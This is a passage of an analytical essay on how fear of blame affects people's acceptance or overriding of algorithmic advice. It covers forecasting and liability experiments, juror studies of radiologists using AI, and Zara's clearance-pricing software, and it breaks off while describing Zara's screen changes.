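Experiments can separate motives that look the same in acceptance figures. In an online study, Aschauer and colleagues gave managers a deliberately poor sales forecast and let them change it. Some managers also learned that they wouldn't have to explain a wrong forecast if they left it unchanged. The task was forecasting, so the study applies to pricing staff only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close.

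### How the experiment worked

The 143 participants were managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who controlled a budget and supervised at least one person. Each played the head of a business unit that makes walking frames and had to decide how many to produce in the coming year. An advisor recommended a number. Some managers read that this advisor was a human marketing expert, and others that it was an AI specialised in forecasting.

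Everyone saw the same five years of sales, the same past forecasts and the same recommendation for the sixth year. The researchers produced each forecast by adding 70% of the previous year's sales to 30% of the previous year's forecast. This method lags when sales are growing. If sales go from 200,000 to 210,000 to 220,500, and the first two forecasts are both 200,000, the third forecast is 207,000, which is 13,500 too low. The researchers also added random swings to the sales and tuned the method so the past forecasts missed by a lot.

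Managers were warned that if their own forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and suitability for the job, and they would have to write at least 200 characters (about 35 words) explaining the miss. In the "blamable advisor" groups, managers who left the recommendation unchanged didn't have to write an explanation, however wrong it proved. In the "unblamable advisor" groups, managers had to explain a large miss whether or not they had changed the recommendation.

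A manager who cared only about accuracy would make the same adjustment with or without this excuse, because the sales data, the recommendation and the bonus for accuracy were the same in both cases. If managers with the excuse adjust less, they must have some motive besides accuracy. In the earlier threshold rule, the excuse cuts $F$, the blame for a failed acceptance, to roughly zero but leaves $O$, the blame for a failed override, unchanged. The threshold $(O+c)/(F+O)$ is then at least 1, so even a manager who is certain the forecast is wrong has no blame-related reason to change it. Only the bonus, or pride in getting the number right, would make her do so.

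When the researchers asked afterwards, managers who could blame their advisor felt no better advised than the others (a correlation of −0.01). This suggests that they did not take the excuse as a sign of the advisor's quality, which they might have done because a board that forgives people for following an expert presumably thinks the expert is good.

### Results for the human expert and the AI

| Advisor | Excuse for leaving the forecast unchanged | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
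| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

When the recommendation came from the human expert, managers who had the excuse adjusted it, on average, a little over half as much as those who didn't. Because the recommendation was poor, their smaller adjustments left larger errors. When it came from the AI, managers who had the excuse adjusted it slightly more than those who didn't, and the two groups' errors were almost identical.

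These averages are hard to interpret because managers avoided having to explain a miss only if they left the forecast unchanged. A manager who cut her correction from 6% to 3% still had to explain a miss. The drop from 5.05% to 2.76% could mean that about ten of the 23 managers left alone a forecast they would otherwise have changed, while the rest adjusted as usual. It could also mean that all 23 adjusted less, which would be strange behaviour for people trying to avoid an explanation. The number who changed nothing would be a more direct test, but Aschauer and colleagues report only the average size of the adjustments.

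They also ran a regression that controls for age, sex, work experience, trust in the advisor and satisfaction with the advice. Among managers with a human expert, the excuse lowered adjustments by 2.90 percentage points (p = 0.008, so a gap this large would be rare if the excuse had no effect). For managers with the AI, a separate term adds 4.12 points, so the excuse raised adjustments by 1.22 points. The researchers treat the 2.90-point reduction as support for the general hypothesis that managers rely more on blamable advisors, although it applies only to those with a human expert. Across both kinds of advisor, the average adjustment was 5.1% without the excuse and 4.7% with it.

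The evidence that managers treated the AI differently is weaker. The 4.12-point term has a p-value of 0.059, and a 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to a little over 8 points. The rise in forecast error with the human expert has a p-value of 0.090 on a test for a rise only, or about 0.18 on a test for a change in either direction. The results also don't rule out an effect of the excuse with the AI. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of all the adjustments, the effect could be anywhere from a 1.5-point drop to a 3-point rise.

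When the regression also includes how responsible managers felt, how competent they thought the advisor was and how accurate they expected their forecast to be, the 2.90-point effect shrinks to 1.64 points (p = 0.096). This is compatible with blame avoidance, because if the excuse works by making managers feel less responsible, controlling for that feeling should shrink its estimated effect. Managers with the excuse did feel less responsible, both with the human expert (p = 0.001) and with the AI (p = 0.010). With the AI, though, they corrected the forecast as much as managers without the excuse.

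### Avoiding blame or avoiding writing

The excuse let managers skip writing a short explanation. The paper doesn't describe it as stopping the board from questioning their competence, so it may have protected them from blame less than its label suggests.

Managers may have wanted to avoid writing rather than blame, and their pay makes this a serious alternative explanation. They received €1.25 plus a bonus of up to 67 cents that depended on the unit's profit. The median payment was €1.32 for 16 minutes, or about eight cents a minute. With the human expert, forecasts were 1.42 percentage points less accurate when managers had the excuse, which would have cost each of them about five cents. Writing 35 words takes perhaps a minute, so a manager with no fear of blame could sensibly give up five cents to avoid it.

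Adjusting the forecast also rarely spared managers from writing an explanation. The published averages imply that the unadjusted recommendation missed by roughly 20%. To come within the permitted 10%, a manager would have had to move it by at least about 10% in the right direction, but the average adjustment was only about 5%. Managers couldn't know this in advance, but they could see on the chart how badly earlier forecasts had done.

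Aschauer and colleagues reply that people who only wanted to avoid writing would have behaved the same way with either advisor. This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on the difference with the p-value of 0.059. It also creates a problem for their own explanation. The rules gave managers the same excuse with the AI as with the expert, so a manager who took them at face value was equally safe with both. Aschauer and colleagues therefore suggest that managers expected their superiors to blame a person more readily than a program. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't ask managers what they expected superiors to think. (Observers in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) did assign slightly more responsibility to human advisors than to AI ones, but they didn't punish the person who followed human advice any less.)

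The researchers also read the managers' explanations. Some managers said they had tried to correct a bad forecast but hadn't gone far enough, while others defended their decision or said they had needed more data. These answers suggest that the writers cared about accuracy, or wanted to seem to. Managers who left the forecast alone avoided writing an explanation, so the answers aren't evidence about them.

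The researchers' screening of participants also made the comparison less random than the original assignment. They started with 225 managers and excluded 82 who answered a comprehension question wrongly, which left 87 managers without the excuse and 56 with it. If the two groups began at equal size, the screening removed about 23% of the first and 50% of the second, perhaps because the excuse made the rules more complicated. The remaining managers with the excuse may have been more careful readers than those without it, and careful readers might be better both at spotting a bad forecast and at noticing how to avoid explaining it.

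It is also unclear how many managers doubted the forecast. On seven-point scales, managers rated the advisor's competence at 4.5 on average and their own trust in it at 4.0. Those ratings are mild for an advisor with such a bad record. Managers who made larger changes expected their final forecasts to be more accurate, so some had seen the problem. Others may have changed little because they thought the recommendation was about right. Such managers should be equally common with and without the excuse, apart from the effects of screening, so they can't easily explain the difference found with the human expert. But a small adjustment by one manager isn't evidence that she was protecting herself, since she may have thought the recommendation was about right.

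### When software can take the blame

Aschauer and colleagues explain the AI results by what they call social competence, the ability to handle conversation and criticism. An AI that seems to have this ability might make a more convincing scapegoat. Among managers who could blame the AI, those who rated its social competence below the median adjusted the forecast by 6.85% on average. The others adjusted it by 4.48% and made larger errors, 18.94% against 15.85%.

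Both results are tentative because they come from splitting 33 people into two groups. The p-value is 0.076 for the difference in errors and 0.071 for the matching term in the regression, which uses all 143 managers.

The measure of social competence is also a poor test of whether a manager thinks a forecasting program could take the blame in front of a board. Its four items come from a questionnaire about robots and measure how comfortable someone is around machines, including whether they would feel nervous operating a robot in front of others or paranoid talking with one. A simpler interpretation is that people who are at ease with machines are more willing to leave an AI's forecast alone when that saves them trouble. Even managers who were at ease with machines adjusted the forecast more than those who could blame a human expert, who changed it by 2.76%.

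The study moderately supports the general claim that managers will keep a poor figure if that spares them from explaining it. For software, the support depends on who uses it and probably on how the employer treats it. The experiment presented the AI in a few lines of description with a visibly bad record, whereas pricing staff usually work with a system that their company chose, paid for and told them to use. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers may find it easy to blame a forecasting system that their superiors impose on the whole company, even if the managers don't consider it socially competent. They also expect a persistently bad advisor to become less useful as a scapegoat once superiors notice its record.

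*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) gives some reason to think that office norms matter. People in the UK imagined being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. They reported more regret when the consultant had used an AI tool than when the consultant had asked a senior analyst, but the difference was smaller if colleagues or the boss normally used AI. The experiment measured regret about an imagined failure and assigned participants an advisor, so it offers no direct evidence about how much people rely on AI. Still, it fits the idea that following software feels safer when others follow it too.

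### Newer experiments on accountability and AI advice

No one seems to have published a replication of the managers' experiment with larger groups. Several newer experiments vary something close to accountability and suggest that its effect depends on what people have to answer for.

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) varied how almost 1,500 participants were paid for estimating prices. Participants received a fixed sum, pay based on their own performance, or pay based on a contest with others. Both kinds of performance pay made them work longer and rely more on the algorithm than fixed pay did. These schemes held people accountable through money and gave them no excuse for following bad advice. People with more at stake may follow software because they expect it to help them, so a company can't infer fear of blame just because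 adherence rises with the stakes. In an earlier abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, the researchers noted that incentives had reduced reliance on algorithms in experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), apparently because people put effort into their own judgement instead.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, comes closer to testing responsibility for errors. The researchers surveyed 1,261 human-resources and finance managers, then asked them to review and sign off five documents containing deliberate mistakes. Managers were told that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. These labels had no detectable average effect on the main outcomes. But 23% of the managers worked at organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts.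 In this group, managers told that the documents came from an AI employee assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the accountability than those told that they came from an AI tool. They also caught 16% fewer errors and asked for further review 44% more often.

Handing responsibility to software can therefore go with both less checking and more caution. A manager who sends a document to someone else protects herself, but she also gives the company another chance to find the mistake. The results come from a subgroup of fewer than 300 managers, whose firms were more often large or in technology and finance. The label also changed how managers thought about the AI in general, so the experiment can't show that the shift in accountability caused the weaker checking.

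Software can also make staff easier to blame. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers at public employment agencies in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The caseworkers saw predictions of how long a random half of 3,183 job seekers would stay unemployed. The agencies wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but the caseworkers put extra effort into those with short predictions. Arni and Körtner argue that when the software predicts a quick return to work, a supervisor can more easily blame the caseworker if the person stays unemployed. They infer this motive from a model, because the experiment varied what caseworkers saw and not how supervisors judged them. The software predicted results rather than recommending actions, so accepting its figure gave caseworkers no excuse.

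A trial now under way tests accountability more directly. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to recruit about 400 people to forecast product demand. One group works without AI. The other four receive AI forecasts, with different information about how reliable the tool is and about whether the participant or an outside analytics team answers for its errors. Participants make a forecast before they see the AI's, and the main measure is how far they then move towards it:

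$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{initial forecast}}{\text{AI forecast} - \text{initial forecast}}.$$

Someone who first forecasts 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 puts a weight of 0.75 on the AI's forecast. Recording her first forecast shows how far she disagreed with the AI, which the managers' experiment couldn't show. But a high weight could still mean that the AI changed her mind.

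A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will test three parts of accountability separately: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Employers often combine blame with monitoring, so this could help distinguish the fear of blame from the effect of being monitored. The participants come from an online panel and needn't be managers. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

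## Who is blamed when a followed recommendation turns out wrong

In Aschauer and colleagues' experiment, the researchers told managers in advance which failures they would have to explain. At work, someone else decides how much to blame an employee after a failure. If that person blames her as much for accepting a bad price from the software as for setting one herself, accepting it doesn't protect her, even if she believes it does.

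Several experiments have asked people to judge others, but none tested supervisors of pricing staff. The participants were mostly members of the public, who played jurors or decided how much money someone should gain or lose, so the evidence applies to pricing only by analogy.

### Three versions of the same failure

Suppose the hotel charges €149 for that Saturday, the wedding party goes elsewhere and forty rooms stay empty. The employee could have accepted the software's recommendation of €149, overridden its recommendation of €118, or chosen €149 herself because the hotel has no pricing software. The price and the loss are the same in all three cases, so any difference in blame must come from the recommendation.

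The threshold rule compares $F$ and $O$, the blame in the first two cases. Comparing each with the blame at the hotel without software helps explain any gap between them. If people blame her less for accepting €149 than for choosing it without software, following the software protects her. If they blame her more for overriding €118 than for choosing €149 without software, overriding carries a penalty. Both effects push her towards accepting, but for the company, protection reduces the blame for bad prices, while a penalty makes it riskier for her to use her own judgement than it was before the company bought the software.

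### Jurors judging radiologists

The best test of all three versions comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who were being sued. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants read nothing about AI, some read that an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and others read that the system had found it.

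When the radiologist missed the bleeding and the story included no AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. That figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* treats the 56% and the 50% as no different. The radiologist was therefore blamed more for disagreeing with the software, but agreeing with it gave little or no protection compared with having no software at all.

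The penalty was also moderate. If the blame a radiologist expects is her chance of losing the case, then $F$ is 0.5 and $O$ is about 0.75. With no other cost of overriding, the threshold is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. An employee facing judges like these would voice only the doubts she was at least 60% sure of. The attitudes of these jurors are not enough to explain the earlier example, in which a failed override brought five times the blame.

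Hindsight probably explains part of the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. An AI system that flags the abnormality points it out before the radiologist makes the mistake. Similarly, when an employee's override fails, the pricing log shows the better price next to the one the employee chose, but it contains no better price when an accepted recommendation fails.

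Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling jurors the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "no bleeding" results that are wrong, reduced the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right and become more sympathetic once they learn it isn't. That explanation fits a radiologist who contradicted the AI better than one who agreed with it. If the radiologist agreed, a low error rate might have made trusting the AI seem reasonable.

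A follow-up preprint by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In it, 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning of bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7% sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI and then again with it. Penn State Health News covers the study in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

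That is close to the figures for radiologists who had no AI or whose AI also missed the bleeding, though those figures came from different participants. The penalty nearly disappeared even though the radiologist made the same mistake and ignored the same warning. Jurors may have valued the independent first opinion or just the extra effort of a second look. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who gave an independent opinion also read the scan twice.

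### When the recommendation is also the usual choice

Two experiments on cancer treatment show that blame also depends on what the software recommended. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had US adults read about a doctor whose patient was harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's approved AI system had recommended either the usual dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either accepted the recommendation or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and also ran it with German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical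 experts, whereas juries decide the verdict in American courts.

The averages below are grouped by the dose the patient received, so neighbouring columns show the same treatment with and without the software's support. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| Judges | Usual dose, as recommended | Usual dose, against the recommendation | Unusual dose, as recommended | Unusual dose, against the recommendation |
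| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but the intervals it reports imply about 6.07.)

In all eight pairs, the judges viewed the doctor who had followed the software more favorably. The gaps for German doctors judging the usual dose and German adults judging the unusual dose could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so the results can't separate protection for following the software from a penalty for rejecting it.

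Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American results as a successful replication. The pattern did repeat, but the software's support added only 0.42 points for either dose in 2023, compared with 1.22 in 2020. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the two samples also came from different survey companies, and both teams excluded many participants who failed their checks (nearly half of the Americans in 2023). The later figure is probably the safer guide, which suggests the effect is small.

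A doctor has one recommendation in front of her, so she would compare accepting it with rejecting it. In 2023, when the software recommended the usual dose, Americans rated accepting it at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were practically the same, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation goes back to normal practice, and she can defend her decision on that basis.

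If supervisors think similarly, the hotel employee is in the worse position. The software recommends an ordinary Saturday rate, and she wants an unusual one because of the wedding. If €149 fails, she will have gone against both the software and the hotel's habits. Private information is often about unusual events, so blame may discourage overrides most when the employee has the most to add.

### Advice from people and advice from machines

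*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* also compares all three versions and uses real money, but the choices it studies don't involve a mistake. People chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by a person or by GPT-4, and others read no advice. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point they spent took three from the person who had made the choice.

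*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* reports that judges spent 5.41 points on average punishing a selfish choice made without advice (a fine of about 65p). They spent 4.34 points (52p) if the person had followed advice to be selfish and 6.12 (73p) if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by 1.07 points, while ignoring generous advice increased it by 0.71. The implied threshold is 6.12/(4.34 + 6.12), or about 0.59, almost the same as for the radiologists.

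Judges punished people almost equally for following selfish advice from a human (4.35 points) and from the AI (4.33). On a responsibility scale from 0 (all on the person choosing) to 100 (all on the advisor), the average was about 38 for a human advisor and 36 for the AI, compared with 16 when the person had ignored a human's advice. Whether someone followed the advice therefore affected responsibility about ten times as much as whether the advisor was a human or an AI. The managers who used a human expert but not an AI to avoid blame would have gained nothing from that distinction with these judges.

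A selfish choice differs from a pricing error. Someone who reads a plea for generosity and keeps the money anyway may look like a worse person than someone who never read it, whereas an employee who overrides a price is usually trying to help her employer. But judges punished even generous choices slightly more if the person had ignored advice to be selfish (about 2.2 points against 1.9). This suggests that character doesn't fully explain the punishment, and it looks like a small penalty for ignoring advice of any kind.

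Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found a difference between machines and people. They begin with Lufthansa, whose fares rose sharply after the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017. Lufthansa pointed to its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier and colleagues wanted to know whether companies can in fact avoid blame this way.

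The 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on the chooser's own answers or on an agent's. For half the participants the agent was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to do as well as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

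After a failure, people whose own answers had been wrong received an average reward of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30 (p = 0.041). When the alternative was delegating to another person, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83, a gap that could easily be chance. Delegating to the algorithm did not reduce the reward after a success. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people. This goes a little beyond their results, because they report no direct test of whether the 44-cent gap for machines is significantly larger than the 10-cent gap for people.

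Delegating also differs from accepting a recommendation, because the participants never saw the algorithm's answer and couldn't have corrected it. The closest equivalent in pricing is an employee who switches on auto-accept, or a company that lets software set prices without review. An employee who looks at €118 and clicks "accept" has had a chance to reject the price, and a judge may hold that against her.

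### The moral crumple zone

The opposing view is that humans often have little control in practice, but people blame them anyway. M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Feier and colleagues' summary, humans who work with machines may have to take the blame even for accidents outside their control. On this view, the hotel employee whose name is on forty prices protects the software and those who chose it from blame.

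Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of how this could happen. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm such as lost business data or a leaked manuscript. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

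About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. When the AI was removed from the list, at least part of its share went to the user, the victim or both, rather than to the company that deployed it, in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

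That participant was unusual. When shares of blame must add up to 100%, removing one name automatically raises the other shares, so Nguyen and colleagues also checked who received more than a proportional increase. By that measure, blame moved to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 judgements, and the user was among the recipients in only 16. The experiment also had no comparison group that simply answered the question twice, so some of the movement may be people changing their minds. It shows that blame can shift from software to its user, but not that this usually happens.

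The hotel's month-end report is like the second round of questions in that it has a line for the employee but none where a supervisor could blame the software. A supervisor who thinks the software was 60% at fault for an accepted price can still raise the matter only with the employee.

Blame asymmetry and the moral crumple zone can occur together, since a supervisor may blame an employee heavily for a bad price she accepted and even more heavily for a bad price of her own. But they affect her decisions differently. If $F=1$ and $O=5$, with no other costs, her threshold is 5/6, or 0.83. If her supervisor adds 5 units of blame to every failure, whoever proposed the price, then $F=6$ and $O=10$, and the threshold drops to 10/16, or 0.63. The added blame makes her more willing to act on a doubt, because accepting a bad price now also brings heavy blame.

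Punishing a pricing analyst for following a wrong recommendation works only if she had doubts she could act on. If she has a few minutes to check forty prices and cannot see how the software reached them, she will miss most of its errors, however severely her boss punishes her for them.

### What makes following software safer

Who gets blamed probably depends a lot on the software's reputation. The chemotherapy experiments described an approved system in routine use, and the jurors in Bernstein's experiment may have assumed that AI rarely errs. Overriding such a system looks rash. If everyone in the office knows that the software handles holiday weekends badly, a supervisor is more likely to ask why the employee let a holiday price through. None of these experiments gave the software a bad record, so they didn't test this.

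Blame also depends on whether the employee could have seen the error. If the software recommends €11.80 for a room that normally costs €118, anyone should notice, and accepting the rate would look negligent. A rate that is €31 too low looks ordinary even afterwards. The moral crumple zone is most likely to appear between these extremes, when an error is hard to notice at the time but looks obvious after the rooms sell out in an hour.

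Whether an error is discovered can affect an employee's choice more than how harshly others would judge it. If the hotel discovered every failed override but only one in five failed acceptances, an employee facing judges like the radiology jurors would need to be 88% sure that a recommendation was wrong before overriding it, instead of 60%. Jurors always know that something went wrong, so these experiments leave out undetected errors, which may be the main reason accepting is safer at work.

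Customers judge differently from courts. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, about 1,600 people imagined receiving the results of a lung scan. They rated the radiologist lowest, and were least willing to follow the radiologist's advice, when the radiologist's assessment was less serious than the AI's. They responded as well to a radiologist whose assessment was more serious than the AI's as to one who agreed with the AI or didn't use it. So the participants objected only to a disagreement that might harm them. Hotel guests would presumably object to an employee who raised the recommended price but not to one who cut it, while her supervisor might object only to the cut.

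Courts have little experience of such cases so far. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, and cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting the first negligence claims against England's health service that name AI as a possible factor. An ordinary pricing mistake rarely reaches a court. A supervisor usually judges it instead, and she differs from a juror in ways that could help or hurt the employee. She sees hundreds of the employee's decisions, so she can put one failed override in context. But she may also have helped choose the software, which would make her reluctant to blame it.

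### The blame that employees expect

An employee acts on the blame she expects, which may differ from the blame she would receive. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, 56% of those who could delegate to the algorithm did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants mostly delegated when they thought their own attempt at the puzzles had gone badly. If others did blame people less for relying on a machine, the participants didn't take advantage of it.

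Doctors may also overestimate the legal risk of following AI advice. Legal scholars had warned that fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from following unusual AI advice, but Tobia and colleagues found that rejecting it was no safer. Most European radiologists in a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout* evidently didn't see the software as a way to escape blame. In that survey, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

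Pricing staff could just as easily err the other way and fear overrides more than they need to. A supervisor may be relaxed about a failed override, but an employee who always accepts the recommendation will never see how she reacts to one.

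## Clearance prices at Zara: how feedback changed managers' overrides

Managers who set clearance prices at the Spanish fashion chain Zara rejected the software's recommendations so often that the company changed their screens to persuade them to follow it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used Zara's own records to study seven clearance sales from winter 2010 to winter 2013. The study covers real prices but had no random assignment.

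Zara holds two clearance sales a year, each lasting two to three months. In each country, one manager decides every week which prices to cut, with help from a small pricing committee. She prices garments in sets that Zara calls categories, and every garment in a category has the same clearance price. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, give the example of a group called "basic skirts", which sold at four prices during the season, from €19.99 to €35.99. In the sale, the manager might cut the cheapest skirts to €9.99 and all the others to €19.99. A category's price can't go back up, and two categories that merge can't separate again, so each merger leaves the manager with one fewer price to set for the rest of the sale.

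### Selling out or earning more

Before Zara had the software, managers worked from a weekly report that showed how long each category's stock would last at the current rate of sales. If the stock would outlast the sale, they usually cut the price. They also cut prices to merge categories. Zara had no formal rule, but managers generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

This rule of thumb can lose money. Suppose a manager has 1,000 skirts priced at €19.99 and is selling 100 a week, with six weeks left. The stock would last ten weeks, so she cuts the price to €9.99. Even if every skirt then sells, she takes in only €9,990. If she had left the price alone, she would have sold 600 skirts for €11,994 and had 400 left for a wholesaler. To find such gains, the software forecasts demand at different prices and searches for the set of prices that will bring in the most revenue over the whole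 sale, within Zara's rules about merging and increases.

Caro and Gallien built the software with Zara's pricing team and tested it in Belgium and Ireland in early 2009. It recommended prices for 12 groups of women's clothes in Belgium and for the other eight groups in Ireland. Managers priced the remaining groups in each country as before. Using the rest of Western Europe as a baseline, Caro and Gallien estimate that the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The estimate falls to about 5.3% if it includes one Irish group for which managers repeatedly rejected the recommendations.

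The trial tested the software together with human review. The pricing committee and the country managers had to approve its prices, and they accepted most of them. In the Irish group, they kept their own prices one week, and the software's sales forecast for those prices turned out 35% too high. They suspected that the software recommended high prices because it overestimated demand, so they also rejected its advice in the following weeks.

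### How often managers overrode

After the software reached more countries, managers followed it less than Zara had expected. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the software but could override it. In other countries, franchise companies ran the stores, and their managers could ignore it.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca count any price other than the recommended one as an override. For the winter 2010 sale, which covered 56 countries, they used a two-step statistical model. The first step estimates what made a manager more likely to override. The second estimates the percentage difference between the manager's price and the recommended one when she did override, and corrects for the fact that overridden prices weren't a random sample. Both steps allow for differences between countries, weeks and types of clothing.

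| Winter 2010 sale | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Chance of an override, for each extra week the stock would last | +0.91 points | +0.98 points |
| Size of the deviation, for each extra week | +1.25 points | +0.90 points |
| Chance of an override, for each extra price to set | +2.64 points | −1.50 points |
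| Size of the deviation, for each extra price | +2.62 points | No clear change |

The adherence figures overstate how often the software changed managers' decisions. At least half of its recommendations were to keep the current price, so a manager who did nothing would have matched them. The study can't show what managers would have charged without the software.

Overrides were mostly price cuts, and they became more common as stock became harder to clear. If sales of those 1,000 skirts slow from 100 to 50 a week, the stock will last 20 weeks instead of ten. The model implies that a manager of Zara's own stores would then be about 9 percentage points more likely to override, which is a moderate effect for such a large slowdown.

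The estimates for the size of the deviations are less reliable. Both steps use the same variables, so the correction depends heavily on the assumed form of the model. For Zara's own stores, the estimated correlation between the steps is 1.00, the highest possible value. The estimates for whether managers overrode don't have this problem.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think managers were still following the old rule of thumb. The new screen copied the old reports and displayed stock and sales prominently, and unsold clothes are easier to notice than revenue that never came in. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove what managers were thinking. *Essays on Social and Behavioral Aspects of Apparel Supply Chains*, Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's earlier version of the work, also mentions loss aversion: managers may have disliked leftover stock more than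 they valued an equal gain in revenue.

Managers may also have had a good reason to clear stock, because old clothes take up space that a shop needs for its new collection. Caro and Gallien say this space is hard to value, so the software accounts for it only indirectly, by reducing the number of different prices as the sale goes on. A manager who cut prices to free up shelves might have been counting a real cost that the software missed.

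Fear of blame could also have encouraged these overrides, although neither study measured it. If the manager accepts the recommended price of €19.99 and 400 skirts are left, everyone can see the failure, but if she cuts the price to €9.99 and sells out, the lost revenue is much harder to see. She would then be blamed more for accepting a bad recommendation than for making a bad override, which is the reverse of the hotel employee's position.

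### When overriding saves work

Managers of Zara's own stores were 2.64 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation for each extra price they had to set within a group. In contrast, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a study by Snyder and colleagues in which workers relied more on an algorithm when their workload was higher.

The merging rule probably explains much of this. When managers overrode the software, they usually ended up with one category fewer than it recommended. Rejecting its advice took some effort that week but saved them a decision every week afterwards. In the threshold rule, an override that saves work has a negative $c$. If both kinds of failure bring blame of 1 and $c$ is −0.2, the threshold is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so a manager would override even when she thought the software was slightly more likely to be right. For RealPage's clients, rejecting took more work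 than accepting, because they could accept rents all at once but had to reject them one at a time.

Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to override for each extra price, though the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers saw the software as a tool for the harder cases. They also point out that managers of Zara's own stores all worked at its headquarters in Spain, where they may have wanted to prove themselves to colleagues, while franchise managers worked separately. Both explanations are guesses, but the results suggest that a heavier workload can make staff either more or less likely to override, so a company can't assume that its busiest employees are the ones deferring to the software.

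### Two changes to the screen

Zara wanted managers to pay more attention to revenue, so it changed what the software showed them. From the summer 2011 sale, it displayed a figure called Y for each group of clothes:

$$Y = 100 \times \frac{\text{revenue from the clearance sale}}{\text{value of the initial stock at regular prices}}.$$

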